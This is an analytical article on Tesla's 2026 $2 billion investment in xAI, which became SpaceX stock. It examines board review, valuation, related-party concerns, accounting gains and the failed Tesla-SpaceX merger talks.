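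Some critics exaggerate in the other direction. The Deep Dive's *Tesla Doubles Down On xAI With $2B Investment Even After Shareholders Said No* suggests a firm refusal. Electrek (2025), which opposed the investment and called it a bailout, was more accurate. It reported on the day of the meeting that shareholders had not authorized the investment, but that more had voted for it than against. The board had asked for shareholders' views, and the unclear result left it free to do more or less what it liked.

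### The 2026 annual meeting

Tesla's shareholders next met on December 3, 2026, and did not vote on xAI or SpaceX. The ballot had three items, according to Li Dan's Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn (2026): board elections, an advisory vote on executive pay for 2025, and the choice of auditor. Shareholders re-elected Musk, Denholm and JB Straubel and approved the pay. Tesla's campaign page for the meeting, *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), listed the launch of Terafab, a joint venture with SpaceX, among the year's achievements, but shareholders did not vote separately on the venture.

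By then a much larger deal was under discussion. Tesla and SpaceX had each set up a special committee in October to consider a merger, and Denholm, who leads Tesla's, told the meeting that the talks had progressed but had not produced an agreement. According to Li, Musk says he has stayed out of the negotiations, while SpaceX says any deal still needs his approval. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*, Musk would have a personal interest in the outcome beyond his shares, because his Tesla pay awards would pay out quickly in a merger with SpaceX.

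Unlike the investment in xAI, a merger would need shareholders' approval. It would take at least 1.98 billion votes, more than half of all Tesla shares outstanding, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). That is almost twice as many as Proposal Seven received, and unvoted shares would have the same effect as votes against.

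## The $2 billion purchase and whether it was fair to Tesla

On January 16, 2026, Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's Series E preferred stock, on what it called the same market terms that other investors in the round had accepted. It told shareholders twelve days later, in its fourth-quarter letter. The companies also signed a framework agreement to look for AI projects to work on together.

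Tesla said in the letter that it was bringing AI into the physical world while xAI made digital products such as Grok, and that the two agreements would help Tesla deploy AI in its own products on a large scale. On the earnings call, Musk suggested Grok could manage a large fleet of driverless cars or direct a group of Optimus robots. He also said Tesla was doing what shareholders had asked, although the proposal to invest had failed.

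These are better reasons for working with xAI than for owning part of it, and Tesla was already getting services from xAI under ordinary contracts. Musk did describe the Digital Optimus project as part of the investment agreement, and Teslarati called the project the investment's first major outcome, so xAI may have joined partly because Tesla was investing. But Musk ran both companies, so it is hard to see why he needed a $2 billion share purchase to get them to cooperate.

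Tesla could easily afford the shares. They cost $2 billion, about 4.5% of the $44.1 billion in cash and short-term investments that Tesla (2026) reported for the end of 2025.

### Who reviewed the deal

Tesla's policy on related-party transactions required the board's audit committee to approve the purchase. According to Tesla, the committee's members in April 2026 were Denholm, Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, former Chipotle executive Jack Hartung and media executive James Murdoch. If the same four served in January, the committee did not include either Musk brother or Ehrenpreis, the Tesla director who also sits on SpaceX's board.

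The policy is fairly loose. Once the committee has considered the terms, it can approve or reject the deal at its discretion. As Tesla describes it, the policy doesn't require an outside valuation.

Some committee members may also have had investments that overlapped with Musk's. Tesla listed seven directors who, personally or through affiliated funds, had made minority investments in companies that were tied to other Tesla directors or did business with Tesla. The list included three of the four audit committee members, Gebbia, Hartung and Murdoch, but not Denholm. The board concluded that none of these investments was large enough to affect the directors' judgment, but Tesla did not name the companies or give the amounts. The investments could be in xAI or SpaceX, or in a company unrelated to Musk, such as the battery recycler run by another director, JB Straubel.

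In its accounts of the purchase, Tesla also doesn't say whether Musk recused himself. In the same quarterly report that records the purchase, Tesla explained that two disinterested directors had reviewed an agreement about Musk's 2018 stock options, and that both Musk brothers had recused themselves when the board approved it. For the xAI shares, it reported only that it had received regulatory approval and completed the investment. Musk may well have recused himself from that decision too, but shareholders can't confirm this from what Tesla has reported.

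They also don't know how closely the directors examined xAI. Denholm had said before the November vote that the board had not looked at xAI's finances, so the directors had a few months at most to study a company that was losing billions of dollars. Tesla has not described what they did in that time. The short interval is not evidence of a careless review, because ten weeks is long enough to review a minority investment carefully, especially when other investors have just done their own reviews.

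SpaceX acquired xAI 17 days after Tesla signed the purchase agreement on January 16. Musk ran all three companies. If he already expected the acquisition when Tesla signed, Tesla's directors needed to know, because the acquisition would change what Tesla was buying. Tesla's filings don't show whether he told them.

### What Tesla paid for its share of xAI

Tesla's later filings give neither a price per share nor a valuation of xAI, but other figures allow an estimate. Forbes valued Musk's 49% stake at $122 billion just after the round, which puts the whole company at about $249 billion. Tesla's share was then

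$2 billion / $249 billion = 0.8%.

Press reports also mentioned a valuation of $230 billion, which may leave out the $20 billion of new money. At that valuation, Tesla's stake was nearly 0.9%.

If xAI was worth only about $187 billion, a quarter less than the purchase price implied, Tesla's $2 billion bought shares worth $1.5 billion. Tesla would then have lost $500 million, or about 13 cents per Tesla share. That is slightly more than its entire profit of $477 million for the first quarter of 2026. Musk would have gained roughly $140 million on net, because he owned a much larger share of xAI than of Tesla.

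The best evidence that Tesla did not overpay is that other investors had agreed to the price first. Ten days before Tesla signed, xAI announced that it had closed the round. It named Fidelity and the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors, and neither had an obvious reason to overpay as a favor to Musk. If Tesla got the same terms, Musk did not set a special price for Tesla, whose shareholders he was supposed to protect.

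Other names on the list are weaker evidence. Nvidia sells xAI its chips, so it could accept a high price for the shares and make some of the money back on hardware. Valor Equity Partners belongs to Antonio Gracias, a former Tesla director and longtime ally of Musk. Even Fidelity's presence shows only that Tesla paid the going rate, which could be too high if investors were all too optimistic about AI. Overpaying for that reason would be bad luck or bad judgment, a much less serious charge than favoring Musk.

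Matching the share price also doesn't make the whole deal fair, because the deal included the framework agreement. Even if Tesla paid the right price for the stock, it could lose money if it contributes more engineering, chips or data to the joint projects than it gets back, or come out ahead if it gets back more.

Tesla took much less risk in another AI deal a few months later. In April 2026 it agreed to buy an AI hardware company for up to $2 billion in Tesla stock and equity awards, but Tesla reported that about $1.8 billion of that depends on conditions such as employees staying and the technology working. For the xAI shares, it paid the full amount in cash. The comparison is a little unfair, because buyers of a small company often hold back part of the price, and investors in a large funding round rarely can.

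### Whether the money was going in a circle

Critics also object that Tesla's money stays among Musk's companies. Tesla buys shares in xAI and xAI buys Tesla's batteries, which makes each company look stronger than it would on its own. At worst, xAI is using Tesla's investment to buy the batteries, so Tesla is funding its own sales.

Tesla's battery sales to SpaceX have so far been too small to earn back its $2 billion investment. In the first quarter of 2026, Tesla took in $87 million from Megapack sales to SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. This was 3.6% of Tesla's energy revenue and 0.4% of its total revenue. The batteries cost Tesla $65 million, leaving a gross profit of $22 million. At that margin, SpaceX would have to buy about $7.9 billion of batteries for Tesla to earn back its investment. xAI was a large Megapack customer well before Tesla bought any shares, so it probably would have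 bought many of these batteries anyway.

Electrek's word "bailout" also seems too strong. SpaceX's AI business spent $7.7 billion on capital investment in the first quarter, a rate that would use up Tesla's $2 billion in a little over three weeks. xAI had just raised far more from other investors. Tesla's money was useful to xAI, but there is no sign that xAI would have failed without it.

The circular dealing among Musk's companies is a bigger problem for valuation. Musk was on both sides when xAI merged with X in 2025 and with SpaceX in 2026. The SpaceX merger reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion, almost exactly what Forbes' figures imply for the funding round. Because Musk controlled both companies, that valuation is not independent evidence about the price Tesla paid. The participation of outside investors in the round is still a better test.

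### How xAI shares became SpaceX shares

Tesla had signed the investment agreement but not yet paid when SpaceX bought xAI, so when Tesla completed its purchase on March 12, it received SpaceX Class A common stock instead of xAI preferred stock.

This meant Tesla gave up whatever priority its Series E shares would have carried. Preferred shareholders are usually paid before common shareholders if a company is sold or shut down. In return, Tesla got stock in a much larger company with an established rocket and satellite business, which probably made a total loss less likely.

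Tesla also ended up with a much smaller share of xAI. Press reports valued SpaceX at $1 trillion in the merger and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Tesla's $2 billion stake was about 0.16% of that, so its indirect share of xAI fell from about 0.8% to 0.16%. Four-fifths of the stake's value was now in rockets and satellites. That might be a better investment, but it differed from the one Tesla had described to shareholders in January, when it justified the purchase by the value of xAI's technology to cars and robots.

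### Gains and losses on the stake

Tesla owns less than 1% of SpaceX, a stake that normally gives an investor no say in how a company is run. Accounting rules still presume that Tesla has significant influence over SpaceX, because Musk is chief executive of both. Tesla chose to record the shares at fair value every quarter, so changes in SpaceX's share price raise or lower Tesla's reported profit even if Tesla sells nothing.

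The table follows the 18,990,195 shares, using Tesla's reported values for March and June and the market price for August.

| Date in 2026 | Value of the stake | Value per share | Gain since purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | $2,002 million | $105 | None |
| June 30 | $3,007 million | $158 | $1,005 million |
| August 4 | $2,380 million | $125 | $378 million |

SpaceX's stock offering in June produced the jump. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) recorded an unrealized gain of $1,005 million, or $763 million after tax, which was more than two-thirds of the quarter's $1,114 million profit. INDmoney, an investing platform, pointed out that without the gain, Tesla's profit would have been $351 million, about 70% less than a year earlier. Tesla excluded the gain from its adjusted profit figure, so readers who looked beyond the headline profit could see how much of it came from SpaceX.

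By August, about five weeks after the quarter ended, more than 60% of the gain had disappeared. Each $10 change in SpaceX's share price now moves Tesla's pretax profit by about $190 million.

The stake probably didn't cause a large loss in the third quarter. Condon (2026), in *Tesla's Q3 profit drops as it prepares for possible merger*, reported earnings of 22 cents a share, or 48 cents without certain items, and gave no separate figure for SpaceX. In the second quarter, stock-based pay alone accounted for 29 cents of Tesla's adjustments. If it cost about as much in the third, it would explain the whole 26-cent difference, and a large loss on SpaceX would be unlikely unless a gain elsewhere, such as on Tesla's bitcoin, offset it.

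The size of the stake seems unchanged. Tesla bought no more SpaceX stock in the second quarter, and its cash flow statement for that quarter shows no sales.

Supporters can fairly say that the investment had made money by the summer, but this doesn't settle whether the directors were right to approve it, because courts generally judge directors by what they knew and how they decided at the time. In January the directors approved an investment in a loss-making AI company. Most of the later gain came from investors' enthusiasm for a combined company with a large rocket and satellite business. By the same reasoning, a fall in SpaceX's shares would not show that the directors had acted wrongly.

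A profitable investment can also have been made at an unfair price. In the earlier example, a quarter of Tesla's payment was excess. At the correct price, the same $2 billion would have bought a third more shares, or about 25.3 million. On August 4 they would have been worth $3.17 billion, $790 million more than the shares Tesla actually had. Xai's other owners would have gained a lot of money at Tesla's expense, even though Tesla's investment showed a profit.

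### Whether anyone has sued over the purchase

Tesla listed no lawsuit over the purchase among the legal proceedings in its first-quarter report. The only derivative suits about xAI it listed were those from 2024.

The fact that no shareholder had sued by then is weak evidence that the deal was fair, because Tesla had adopted its 3% ownership threshold before it made the investment. The shareholders who sued in 2024 can at least argue that the rule came too late to apply to them, but anyone challenging the purchase would find that argument much harder to make.

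### The failed merger with SpaceX

After SpaceX went public, investors began to ask whether it would merge with Tesla. The analyst Tom Narayan wrote in July that his valuation of Tesla included a premium for a possible acquisition by SpaceX, according to Axios' *Tesla earnings train spotlight on SpaceX plans and AI investments* (2026). On an October 20 SpaceX call, Musk told investors about the two special committees and warned that many hurdles remained, Condon reported.

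Tesla said in November that its committee's task was to review closer ties with SpaceX, including a possible merger, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). SpaceX's committee had a narrower task and was considering only a combination.

The talks ended on December 7, four days after Tesla's annual meeting. Tesla said the committees had been "unable to reach agreement on the terms", including the valuation, as quoted in Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). Both committees dissolved, and Tesla ended its advisers' engagements, so this looks like more than a pause. Stumpf reported in *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* that Tesla's shares fell nearly 12% and that analysts thought the company's high valuation might have been an obstacle.

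The collapse is some evidence that directors can stop a deal between Musk's companies when they don't like the price, though it is not clear which company's directors stopped this one. If Tesla's committee thought SpaceX was offering too little, it was protecting Tesla's shareholders from a chief executive who would have gained from terms that favored SpaceX. But SpaceX's committee may have refused instead, because it thought Tesla was asking too much.

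For the merger, Tesla appointed a separate committee that had its own advisers and bargained over the price. Tesla has not described a similar process for the xAI purchase. A $2 billion investment at a price others had already set needs a much less elaborate process than a merger that would have created a company worth an estimated $3.4 trillion. But Tesla could still have told its shareholders which directors approved the purchase, whether any of them owned xAI or SpaceX stock, and whether Musk left the room.
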